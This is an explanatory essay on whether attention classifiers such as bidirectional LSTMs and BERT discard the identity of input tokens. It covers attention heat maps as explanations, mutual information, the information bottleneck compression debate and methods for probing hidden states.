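# Do attention classifiers discard the input tokens their task does not need?

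## Attention classifiers, mutual information and faithful explanations

An attention classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. It bases the label on a weighted average of vectors, one for each word. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the network computes a new set for every text. Since each word gets one weight, researchers often colour the words by weight and offer the heat map as an explanation of the label. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) suspected that such maps mislead because a network trained only on labels may drop the identity of words it does not need. A high weight on a word's vector would then not show that the network used that word.

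*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) prints a heat map for a negative film review, in which the reviewer wonders after fifteen minutes whether to leave the theatre or sleep, and later calls the film a waste of time. The classifier scores the review 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and the map highlights "waste". We can conclude that this word made the score negative only if the vector at its position carries information about the word itself, not just a general impression of a gloomy review, and that information affects the score. Jain and Wallace also constructed a second map for the same review, which mostly highlights "was" and leaves the score at 0.01. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the dispute that followed, which is still about how much the first map explains.

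### The standard model

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observe that the dispute mostly concerns one simple design, a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer on top. This design has four stages.

The first is a lookup table that gives each word in the vocabulary its own list of numbers, called its embedding (300 numbers in Tutek and Šnajder's experiments). A word gets the same embedding wherever it appears, so this stage fully preserves token identity, meaning which word or subword is at a given position.

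Next comes the encoder, which turns the embedding e_t at position t into a hidden state h_t, a vector that also takes in context. A recurrent network does this in order, computing h_t from e_t and the previous state h_{t−1}. Plain recurrent networks have short memories: *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the loss at ten steps or so, against several hundred for a well-trained LSTM (long short-term memory). The LSTM has a second vector, the cell state c_t, and three gates that control it. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from e_t and h_{t−1}:

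c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ means componentwise multiplication, and c̃_t is the candidate content computed from the current word and the previous state. The forget gate f_t sets how much of each component's old content is kept, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1. The input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell appears in h_t. A word may therefore barely appear in its own hidden state because the input gate is nearly shut and little of the word enters the memory, or because the output gate is nearly shut, in which case the word may still appear in a hidden state some positions later. Tutek and Šnajder remark in a footnote that the gates can't be expected to stay fully open all the time, so the LSTM has an inherent bias towards forgetting.

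"Bidirectional" means that a second LSTM runs from the last word back to the first, and h_t joins the two results end to end. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) used joined states of this kind when they introduced attention for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. They said each state contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its position. They attributed this focus, which the architecture does not enforce, to the tendency of recurrent networks to represent recent inputs better.

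The third stage is attention itself. A small network gives each hidden state a score u_t, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

u_t = v · tanh(W h_t + b)

α_t = exp(u_t) / Σ_k exp(u_k)

Three words with scores 1, 0 and 0 get weights of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. In translation, the score also depends on a query, a vector that represents the point the translation has reached. A single review has no query, as Bastings and Filippova note, so designers either use a trained constant instead or omit the query. A common alternative scores each state by its inner product with a learned vector, divided by the square root of the vector's dimension.

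Finally the model forms the weighted sum and applies a linear output layer:

s = Σ α_t h_t

ŷ = σ(w · s + b′)

σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the parameters to make ŷ match the labels, and this objective has no term for individual words. The weight α_t applies to h_t, which depends on every word in the text. Treating α_t as the importance of the word at position t is an extra assumption, as Tutek and Šnajder state explicitly.

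### How a transformer classifier differs

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network built from attention layers instead of recurrence. Each layer computes a new vector for every position by taking an attention-weighted average over all positions, then applies a small network to each position separately. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. The original encoder had six layers with eight heads each.

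Residual connections give a word's identity a direct route to the top of the network, because each step adds to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. The step's output is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the incoming vector and LayerNorm rescales the sum. The additions can still swamp or cancel the identity information in the original vector.

Transformer classifiers are also often trained differently from LSTM classifiers. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained their network on unlabelled books and Wikipedia text. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with a mask symbol, and trained the network to predict the originals. This is a word-level objective, meaning that it ties hidden states to particular words. They then fine-tuned all the parameters on labelled examples. The question for BERT is therefore whether fine-tuning removes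 token information learned in pretraining, whereas an LSTM trained on labels from the start may never have needed to store that information.

BERT puts a special classification token in front of every text, and the output layer receives only that token's final hidden state. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out that the vectors at other positions also carry sentence-level information, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists their omission as a limitation of the design. The final vector at a word's position can therefore still encode the word's identity without influencing the label. There is also no single obvious heat map to inspect, because the smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 sets of attention weights for each position.

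### Entropy and mutual information

Saying that a hidden state has "lost" a word calls for a measure of how much it contained. Suppose that a certain position in a review holds either "film" or "movie", each half the time. Entropy measures the uncertainty about which it is:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

A position that could hold either of two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with 1,000 equally likely words has just under 10 bits. Using natural logarithms gives the entropy in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

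Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, as Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains when Y is known. Let X be the word and Y the hidden state at its position. If "film" and "movie" produce different states, the state identifies the word, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If both words produce the same state, the mutual information is 0. In a noisy case between these two, where the state takes one of two values and indicates the right word nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

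Y can also be the label. Reviewers presumably write "film" and "movie" about equally often in praise and in complaint, so the mutual information between the choice of word and the label is close to 0, and a classifier could discard the distinction without losing accuracy. The information bottleneck principle, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, is to drop as much of the input as possible while keeping what helps to predict the output. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) applies this principle to transformers. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) estimated the mutual information between an input token and its representation at each layer of a transformer, and Tutek and Šnajder adapted their method to the LSTM.

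Mutual information does not depend on how far apart two states are. If one component is 0.7001 for "film" and 0.7002 for "movie", and everything else is equal and free of noise, the state still carries the full bit. A practical method of reading the state might well miss the difference, so failing to extract information does not show that it is absent.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. To show the danger of confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model works. Nobody can detect this by looking at the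 explanation, so Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies, and someone will always find a counterexample to a claim of perfect faithfulness.

In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) define attention weights as faithful if a higher weight means a greater impact on the prediction. They found that an LSTM classifier gave 28.6% of its attention on Yelp reviews to punctuation, which made up 11.0% of the tokens. These weights are useless to people as an explanation, but they could still be faithful in a narrow sense if the hidden states at commas and full stops held a summary of the sentence and the prediction depended on those states.

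Tutek and Šnajder are less strict here. They begin with the same definition, but apply it by having a human reader divide the words into relevant and irrelevant ones, and they call a set of weights faithful if most of the weight falls on the relevant words. This is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a classifier relied on a quirk of the data, such as one director's name, weights that accurately showed this would fail the test.

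### Low weight, ignoring and discarding

"The model does not use this word" can mean that the word's position has a low attention weight. It can also mean that the model *ignores* the word, so that the prediction does not depend on it, or that the model has *discarded* the word, so that its identity can no longer be recovered from the hidden states. One of these can easily be true without all three being true.

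In "the film was not good", a classifier might put nearly all its attention weight on "good" and almost none on "not". The forward LSTM reads "not" before "good", so its hidden state at "good" can encode the negation. Changing "not" to "very" may therefore flip the prediction, whatever the weight on that position. This spread of information from one token into the hidden states at other positions is called context leakage. Bastings and Filippova describe a deliberate version, in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little weight on chosen words that the predictions demonstrably relied on. Conversely, a full stop can get a high weight because the hidden state at its position summarises other tokens, even though replacing it with an exclamation mark would not change the prediction.

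A classifier can also ignore information without discarding it. Suppose its hidden states for "film" and "movie" differ only in a direction that the output layer multiplies by zero and that does not affect the attention scores. The classifier then makes the same prediction for both words, but a probe (a separate model trained to read a property from frozen hidden states) could still tell them apart.

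A word whose identity is missing from every hidden state cannot affect the prediction, because the output layer receives only a combination of those states. But most studies look only at the hidden state at the word's own position. In "not good", for example, "not" could be unrecoverable from its own hidden state and still affect the prediction, because the hidden state for "good" carries information about it.

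To test whether a model ignores a word, one deletes or replaces the word and compares the outputs. Bastings and Filippova caution that the output may change simply because the altered sentence is unlike anything in the training data. To test whether the model discards the word, one uses a probe to try to recover it from the hidden states. If the probe fails, the word may be gone or just hard to extract.

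### The hypothesis as a chain

Tutek and Šnajder start from the observation that classification "in no way incentivizes a model to retain information from the input". Getting from there to misleading heat maps takes four claims:

1. Predicting the labels does not require the identity of most tokens.
2. Training discards the identities that the labels do not require.
3. The hidden states of a text come to resemble one another.
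4. Attention weights then stop pointing to words.

Tasks differ in how much their labels depend on token identity. Tutek and Šnajder note that in a set of hospital records labelled for diabetes, a very small number of tokens identifies the positive cases with high precision. A classifier has to recognise those tokens, whatever it does with the rest. For sentiment, the difference between "good" and "bad" matters much more than the difference between "good" and "fine".

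The step from "not required" to "discarded" most needs evidence. Training can fail to reward a network for keeping information without penalizing it for doing so, and a network with spare capacity could carry "film" and "movie" to the last layer without increasing its loss. The LSTM's tendency to forget makes the step more plausible for that architecture than for a transformer with residual connections.

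Mohankumar and colleagues measure how similar hidden states are by conicity, the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all the states in the text. A value near 1 means the states all point in nearly the same direction. Conicity can be high even when each state still identifies its word, because adding the same large vector to every state raises conicity without making the words any harder to recover. It can also be low when the states no longer identify their words, for instance if they fall into two opposite clusters, one for praise and one for complaint, and contain no other information.

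Attention weights can become uninformative when hidden states resemble each other. In the extreme case, where every h_t equals the same vector h, s = Σ α_t h = h for any attention weights, so moving weight from "waste" to "was" doesn't change the output. If the states are only similar, the effect depends on whether the output layer amplifies their small differences. Weights can also stop identifying individual words even if training discards nothing. A hidden state that preserves its own word perfectly may also contain information about half the sentence through context leakage. It may get a high weight for either reason, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

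## Why classification training might discard token information

Tutek and Šnajder observe that classification training does not reward a network for retaining its input, and they predict that the network "is likely to filter out information irrelevant to the task".

The claim that classification training discards token information has a weak, a middle and a strong version. In the weak version, the loss permits discarding, so a network that merges "film" and "movie" does as well as one that keeps them apart. In the middle version, training favours discarding, so networks usually lose the distinction even though they could have kept it. In the strong version, training forces discarding, so no network can reach a low loss with the distinction intact. The lack of an incentive to keep token information establishes only the weak version. Tutek and Šnajder's own experiments rule out the strong version,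 because networks that received each word's embedding alongside its hidden state classified about as well as ordinary ones. The middle version remains possible, but it requires some pressure in training that removes information.

### The information bottleneck objective

The information bottleneck principle gives one account of such a pressure. Let X be the text, Y its label and Z the representation that the network computes from X. The principle is to choose Z so as to minimise

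I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

I(X; Z) is the amount of information Z retains about the text, and I(Z; Y) is the amount it gives about the label. The objective penalizes the first and rewards the second. The weight β ≥ 0 sets the trade-off, so one extra bit about the label offsets β extra bits about the text.

Suppose every text consists of a sentiment word ("good" or "bad") and a noun ("film", "plot", "cast" or "score"). All eight combinations are equally likely, and the label is the sentiment. The text then has 3 bits of entropy and the label has 1.

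| What Z keeps | I(X; Z) | I(Z; Y) | Bottleneck objective | Lowest possible cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and noun | 3 bits | 1 bit | 3 − β | 0 |
| Sentiment only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − β | 0 |
| Noun only | 2 bits | 0 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

Dropping the noun improves the bottleneck objective by 2 bits, whatever β is. The best choice is to keep only the sentiment if β is above 1 and to keep nothing if β is below 1, because the benefit of a bit about the label is then smaller than the penalty for a bit about the text.

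Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss can reach 0 in both of the first two rows, because a noun that the output layer doesn't use has no effect on its sentiment prediction. Cross-entropy rewards I(Z; Y) but doesn't penalize I(X; Z). The bottleneck principle therefore predicts that the network will discard token information only if something other than the loss penalizes I(X; Z).

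*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* has a more general version of this point. It calls a representation predictively sufficient if seeing the full input as well would not change the best prediction. The paper is about predicting the next token, but for a label the condition is P(Y | X) = P(Y | Z). The expected loss above the lowest achievable level then splits into two parts:

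excess loss = I(Y; X | Z) + E[KL(p_Z ‖ p̂)]

The first part is the information about the label that the text contains and Z lacks. The second is the extra loss when the output layer predicts p̂ instead of p_Z, the best prediction from Z. As an example of the first part, suppose two equally common texts have a 90% and a 10% chance of a positive label. If both produce the same Z, the best prediction for either is 50%, which raises the average loss by 0.368 nats. If two texts have the same chance of a positive label, the lowest achievable loss is the same whether or not they share a Z.

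In an attention classifier, the output layer receives only the weighted sum s, so s must be sufficient for predicting the label, but the individual hidden states need not be. The paper gives the example of a sequence of As and Bs from one of two biased sources, where the number of As minus the number of Bs contains everything that helps to predict the next symbol. AAB, ABA and BAA all give the same difference. If a sentiment label depended only on the balance of positive and negative words, s could contain only that balance. The hidden states could supply it while still identifying their words, or each could contain just a plus or a minus.

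### What the gradient of the loss can remove

Gradient descent changes a network only where a change affects the loss, and in the dot-product version of the classifier we can work out exactly where that is. The output layer computes

w · s + b′ = Σ α_t (w · h_t) + b′

and each weight α_t depends on the hidden states only through their inner products with the learned vector q. The attention and output layers therefore use two numbers from each hidden state, w · h_t and q · h_t. In Tutek and Šnajder's model, h_t has 300 components, 150 from each direction of the LSTM. If "film" and "movie" differ only in the other 298 dimensions, the gradient that these layers send back has no component that would remove the difference. (Additive attention multiplies h_t by a matrix first, so more dimensions can matter.)

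Two things complicate this. The LSTM feeds each hidden state into the next, so information that doesn't affect the output of these layers directly may still disturb later states. If it causes errors there, gradient updates will push against it. The encoder also uses the same parameters for every word, so an update that improves the sentiment signal can, as a side effect, make the representations of two nouns more or less distinct. But neither effect steadily pushes the encoder to discard harmless information.

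Networks also start out with the information. Geiger (2020) notes in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that for almost all weight matrices, most networks map different inputs in a dataset to different hidden vectors. An untrained encoder may arrange words in a way that doesn't help the task, but it rarely maps different words to exactly the same vector. Keeping a word that the task does not need can also lower the training loss. If a director's name occurs in just one training review, a network that recognises the name can predict that review's label perfectly, even though the name doesn't help with new reviews.

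### The dispute over compression

Discarding information does help on new data, which was the original argument for expecting it. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that each layer of a deep network should keep what predicts the label and compress the rest. They cite a bound on how far an estimate of I(Z; Y) from n examples can exceed the true value. The bound grows in proportion to K/√n, where K is the number of values Z can take. In the example above, K is 8 for the representation that keeps everything and 2 for the one that keeps only the sentiment, so keeping everything requires 16 times as many examples for the same guarantee. This argument describes a good representation without showing how training would find it. Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to believe that the training algorithms of the time reached the optimum,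 though they believed that trained layers move towards it.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks, with up to seven layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2, to give a yes-or-no label to each of 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs. The units used tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into. They reported that the layers gained information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase, although nothing in the loss function rewarded compression.

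Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss of input information to gradient noise. Stochastic gradient descent computes each update from a random sample of the training data. Once the error is small, the random variation between samples exceeds the average gradient, and the weights drift among settings that fit the labels about equally well. They argued that this drift maximises the uncertainty that remains about the input once the hidden layer is known. If they were right, ordinary training would favour discarding input information in any deep network.

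In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, the function max(0, x). The compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Using a model with a single hidden unit, they traced the difference to the bins. As the weight into a tanh unit grows, nearly all its outputs end up close to −1 or 1. These outputs occupy two of the 30 bins, so knowing the bin gives about 1 bit of information. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so a larger weight spreads the positive outputs over more bins.

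Saxe and colleagues also tested gradient noise directly by computing every update from the full training set, which removes the randomness. The tanh networks compressed just as before. Their theoretical objection was that random wandering describes how the weights vary from one training run to another, which does not imply that any one trained network fails to distinguish its inputs. I find this argument persuasive, and the full-batch experiment makes gradient noise the weakest of the proposed pressures.

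But another result in the same paper favours Tutek and Šnajder. Saxe and colleagues trained a deep linear network on 100 inputs, 30 that determined the target and 70 that were irrelevant. The hidden layer's total information about the input rose, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell while the network was still learning the relevant ones. Irrelevant inputs that reach the output cause errors, so in this network suppressing them does reduce the loss.

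Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, found that the total information a ReLU network's hidden layers held about the input fell during training. They generated inputs of 500 numbers from a hidden code of 100 numbers and used the sign of the code's first number as the label, so the other 99 were irrelevant. They then trained a five-layer network with no explicit regularisation, which reached 99.1% accuracy on new data. Every hidden layer lost information about the input after a brief rise at the start. When they trained a linear network on a different task, which had no such irrelevant part, the information kept rising. Most words in a film review are probably more like the 99 irrelevant numbers than the first one. However, Gabrié and colleagues had to restrict which aspects of the weights could change to make the calculation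 possible, and they assumed a small amount of noise that the actual network did not have.

Other results are also mixed. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, depending on their random starting weights, and that the average over 50 of them showed no distinct phases. Three other activation functions that do not saturate produced compression on average, though less than tanh did. Of the 20 studies in Geiger's table, six found compression, five found none and nine had inconsistent results.

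Geiger argues that these studies mostly measured the geometry of the hidden vectors. If 512 different inputs produce 512 different vectors, the vectors contain the full 9 bits that identify the input, however close together they lie. An estimate made by sorting the vectors into very fine bins is also about 9 bits. If the vectors form four tight clusters, one for each of four equally common classes, and each cluster fits inside its own bin, the estimate drops to 2 bits. If one bin contains everything, the estimate is 0. A falling estimate can therefore mean that the vectors have clustered or that the whole set has shrunk, even if no two inputs share a vector. Adding noise instead of using bins has the same effect, because the estimate then depends on the distances between vectors relative to the size of the noise.

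Geometric compression can push the states for "film" and "movie" very close together, but the distinction between them is lost only when noise or rounding hides the remaining difference. For example, tanh(10) and tanh(11) differ slightly, but both round to exactly 1 in standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

Measurement problems don't fully explain why results differ. Geiger also describes networks whose units take only two values, for which mutual information is finite and geometry plays no part. Nguyen and Choi calculated it exactly for networks with random binary units and found that it rose throughout training, even when they added a version of the bottleneck objective to the loss. Raj and colleagues used deterministic binary units and found that it fell while the network was fitting the labels. We therefore can't predict from general theory whether an attention classifier will discard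 words, and have to look at its design.

### Pressures in an attention classifier

An LSTM applies tanh to both the new content of its memory and its output, so the ReLU results do not rule out compression by saturation in an LSTM. But even if training drove all 300 components of a hidden state to −1 or 1, the state could still take 2^300 values, or 300 bits of information. Fewer than 16 bits are enough to distinguish all the words in any of Tutek and Šnajder's vocabularies, which range from 15,286 to 41,919 words.

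*Limited width* matters more when a state also has to represent the rest of the text. Treating every word in the vocabulary as equally likely gives a rough upper limit on the information needed to store a text. An average sentence in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film-review excerpts, has 17 words and needs about 240 bits, or less than one per component. An average IMDB review has 234 words and needs about 12 bits per component. The anemia records average 1,927 words and need about 92 bits per component, which is more than a 32-bit number can hold. One state can't store an entire hospital record word by word, but it can easily store the word at its own position. Limited width forces a trade-off between that word and its context only if training on the label favors using most of the state for context.

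*Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a simple decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output in nine trained image networks. Recovery depended strongly on the number of directions in which the input varied, relative to the layer's width, or number of output channels. Where the channels outnumbered the directions, recovery was almost perfect at any depth. When trained layers were compared with random ones of the same shape, the effect of training varied between architectures, so training did not consistently make a layer's input harder to recover in these networks.

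*Forgetting* mainly removes earlier words from a state, which makes the current word more prominent. If a forget gate stays at 0.5, a word's contribution to the memory halves at each step, and after ten steps less than a thousandth remains. The current word fades from its own state only if the input or output gate closes, or if the accumulated memory outweighs it. Training could well close the input gate at "film" if admitting the noun would disturb the memory of an earlier "dreadful". Here again, training would remove information because it does harm, and how often this happens presumably depends on how much the memory already holds.

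*Weight decay* is the closest thing to the penalty that the bottleneck objective has and cross-entropy lacks. It penalizes large weights, so a weight that does nothing to reduce the loss shrinks towards 0. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment on images of handwritten digits in which ReLU networks showed a compression phase with weight decay but not with plain cross-entropy. This is fairly clear evidence that the added penalty caused the compression. Geiger interprets the result as smaller weights shrinking the outputs relative to the noise assumed in the estimate, which would make this compression geometric too.

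Tutek and Šnajder used only a little weight decay, with a coefficient of 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.001. Under plain gradient descent, a weight that received no other gradient would lose a negligible hundred-millionth of its size at each step. Optimisers that rescale the gradient of each weight, such as Adam, can shrink such a weight far faster. However, few weights in an LSTM receive no other gradient, because the ones that process "film" also process "dreadful".

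The pressure I find most plausible is *overwriting by context*, because it comes from the loss itself. Tutek and Šnajder mention it when they suggest that their ordinary model was "filtering or overwriting" its input. Consider the part of the gradient that reaches a hidden state through the weighted sum:

∂L/∂h_t = (ŷ − y) α_t w

In a positive review, y is 1 and ŷ is below 1, so gradient descent pushes every hidden state in the direction of w, in proportion to its attention weight. In a negative review, it pushes them all the other way. The word "film" occurs in both kinds of review, so its hidden state can move in the right direction for each only by encoding context. Training with cross-entropy therefore encourages context leakage into neutral positions, most strongly into those that receive a lot of attention.

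Leakage alone need not erase anything, because w is only one direction out of 300, but leakage combined with saturation can. Suppose that "film" contributes 0.1 to the input of a tanh unit and "movie" contributes 0.2. Without context, the outputs are about 0.100 and 0.197. If the context adds 3 to both inputs, the outputs become 0.9959 and 0.9967, and the difference between them is over 130 times smaller. The distinction still exists, but it is much harder to recover with a probe, and a little noise would hide it. If this happens in most of the units that distinguish the two words, the state will mainly represent the mood of the review. The number of units affected has to be measured.

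These pressures should be weaker in transformers. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) points out that residual connections tend to inhibit compression. It also notes that the bottleneck principle defines irrelevance relative to a particular target, whereas a general-purpose language model must handle questions that aren't known in advance. Pretraining similarly trains an encoder to predict words of every kind, which encourages it to represent the noun as well as the sentiment. Fine-tuning on sentiment labels no longer rewards keeping the noun, but it creates little pressure to remove it.

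## How token identity is measured, and what recurrent classifiers show

Researchers have four main ways to test whether a hidden state still identifies its word. They train a probe to name the word, look for the nearest word embedding, train a decoder to rebuild the input, or cluster the states and estimate the mutual information between clusters and words. A network that has lost no information can still score low on any of these tests.

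### Probes that predict the word

A probe for token identity takes a single hidden state and outputs a probability for each word on a fixed list. The encoder stays frozen because it would otherwise learn to store words while the probe is being trained. The researcher trains the probe on some texts and measures its cross-entropy or accuracy on others. Subtracting the cross-entropy from the entropy of the word gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the state and the word. With 1,000 equally common words, the entropy is 9.97 bits, so if the probe's average cross-entropy is 3 bits, the state carries at least 6.97 bits about the word.

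The bound can be far too low if the probe is too simple. Suppose two components of the state are each 1 or −1, and their signs agree for "film" and differ for "movie". A linear probe can only add up weighted components, so it does no better than guessing if all four combinations are equally common. A probe with one small hidden layer can identify the word every time.

A high score can also mislead, because a probe may predict a word from its context. If the hidden state at "York" contains information about the preceding "New", the probe can predict "York" even if the state contains nothing about "York" itself. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a quantity suited to this problem, which is how much information a predictor can use from one variable beyond what another provides. Measuring it here means comparing a probe that receives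 only the surrounding words with one that also receives the state.

Spiridonov and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some want it minimal, so that a success can be attributed to the representation rather than the probe. Others want it as expressive as possible, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the representation. The right choice depends on the claim. Researchers should try strong probes before claiming that a word is absent from the representation, but a linear probe is enough to show that a linear output layer could read the word.

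### Nearest-neighbour lookup

A lookup compares the hidden state with every word's embedding and returns the closest match. It needs no training, so it can't memorise anything. If it returns the correct word, that word is very easy to read from the hidden state.

A failed lookup shows much less than a successful one, because the lookup assumes that the encoder leaves each word roughly where its embedding was. Suppose the embeddings of "film" and "movie" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder swaps the two components. The lookup then gets every word wrong, although the states still carry the full bit that distinguishes the two words. The result also depends on how distance is measured. *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling* (Tutek, 2022) describes a word decoder that amounts to a nearest-neighbour search by inner product, which favours long embeddings.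 For example, a state of exactly (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 with the embedding (1, 0) but 3 with (3, 3).

Comparing each state with each word's average hidden state, instead of the word's embedding, would fix the swapped example. It would also turn the lookup into a simple trained probe.

### Decoders that rebuild the input

A reconstruction decoder estimates the original vector. Spiridonov and colleagues score theirs by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the input's variance. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always outputting the average input vector scores 0.

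R² gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most, and these may not be the ones that identify a word. Suppose there are four equally common words, two nouns and two verbs, and each embedding has two components. The first is 10 for nouns and −10 for verbs, and the second is 1 for one word in each class and −1 for the other. A decoder that recovers the first component and always guesses 0 for the second gets an R² of 0.99, although it misses one of the two bits that identify the word.

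Spiridonov and colleagues tested how closely R² follows information using black-and-white image patches of 3 by 3 pixels, for which they could calculate the information exactly after adding noise to the encoder's output. The rank correlation between R² and the information retained was 0.97 with the best possible decoder and 0.85 with the best linear one. They also compared task-trained encoders with random ones, as a test of discarding must. In only 67.8% of these pairs did the encoder with the higher linear-decoder R² also retain more information.

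A decoder that writes out whole sentences has the opposite problem, because it also uses its own knowledge of language. It can complete "a waste of" with "time" even if the hidden states don't encode that word.

### Mutual information from clusters

Hidden states are continuous vectors, and mutual information is much easier to compute from samples when the variables are discrete. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov therefore replaced each state with a cluster label. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and subwords and sorted the states into 10,000 clusters with k-means, a method that places k centres so that states lie close to their nearest one. They then calculated the mutual information between words and cluster labels.

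Take 100 occurrences of two words, 50 of "film" and 50 of "movie", and sort their states into two clusters:

| | "film" in A / B | "movie" in A / B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect split | 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 | 1 bit |
| 80/20 split | 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 0.28 bits |
| Even split | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 0 |

In the 80/20 case, someone who knows the cluster can name the word correctly four times in five. The remaining uncertainty is 0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) = 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

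Clustering separates states by their largest differences, whatever causes them. Suppose one component of the state is 10 in positive reviews and −10 in negative ones, and another is 1 for "film" and −1 for "movie". The best division into two clusters separates positive from negative reviews and puts both words in each cluster, so the estimated information about the word is 0 bits. With four clusters, the estimate for the same states is the full bit.

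Too many clusters cause the opposite error. If each of the 100 occurrences gets its own cluster, the cluster number identifies the word and the estimate is 1 bit, even if the states are random noise. Large samples have a milder form of this error. If a million occurrences of 1,000 equally common words fall at random into 1,000 equal clusters, each combination of word and cluster occurs about once on average. Some combinations occur three times and others never, which looks like a pattern, so the estimate is about 0.57 nats when the true value is 0. With 100,000 occurrences, the estimate is about 2.4 nats. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that estimating mutual information from finite samples is difficult, and they checked their findings with canonical correlation analysis, which compares sets of vectors without using clusters.

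### Shannon information and usable information

Even an exact value for the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer would reveal little about an ordinary network. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) consider feedforward networks with fixed weights, no noise and a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh. In these networks, the mutual information is infinite if the input is continuous and, for almost all weights, equals the entropy of the input if it is discrete, so training can't change it in either case.

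Texts are discrete, and the same reasoning probably extends to LSTMs. In exact arithmetic, each state of a bidirectional LSTM would then identify the entire text, including the word at its own position, both before and after training. By this standard, almost no LSTM would discard any of its input tokens.

Adding noise makes mutual information a useful measure, but the result then depends on how much is added. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a single tanh unit to classify the inputs −3, −1 and 1 as one class and 3 as the other. As the weight grew, the four outputs first moved apart, and then the three from the same class converged near −1. With a little noise, the mutual information rose and later fell, which would be reported as compression. With more noise, the three outputs were never distinguishable, and the mutual information only rose.

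They also examined a noise-free network that classified 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Even when they recorded only whether each unit's output was above 0, the estimate stayed at about 9.21 nats in every layer throughout training. That is the natural logarithm of 10,000, so the pattern of signs identified nearly every image. In the later layers, however, images of the same digit moved closer together than images of different digits.

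A more useful quantity takes account of what a particular reader can do with the state. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but they are useless to anyone who can't break it. Xu and colleagues therefore begin by choosing a set V of permitted predictors. For a hidden state h and a word x, the usable information is

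I_V(h → x) = H_V(x) − H_V(x | h)

H_V(x) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach without the state as input, and H_V(x | h) is the lowest with it. In the earlier example, where matching signs mean "film" and opposite signs mean "movie", the usable information is 0 if V contains only linear predictors, and 1 bit if V also contains networks with a hidden layer. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

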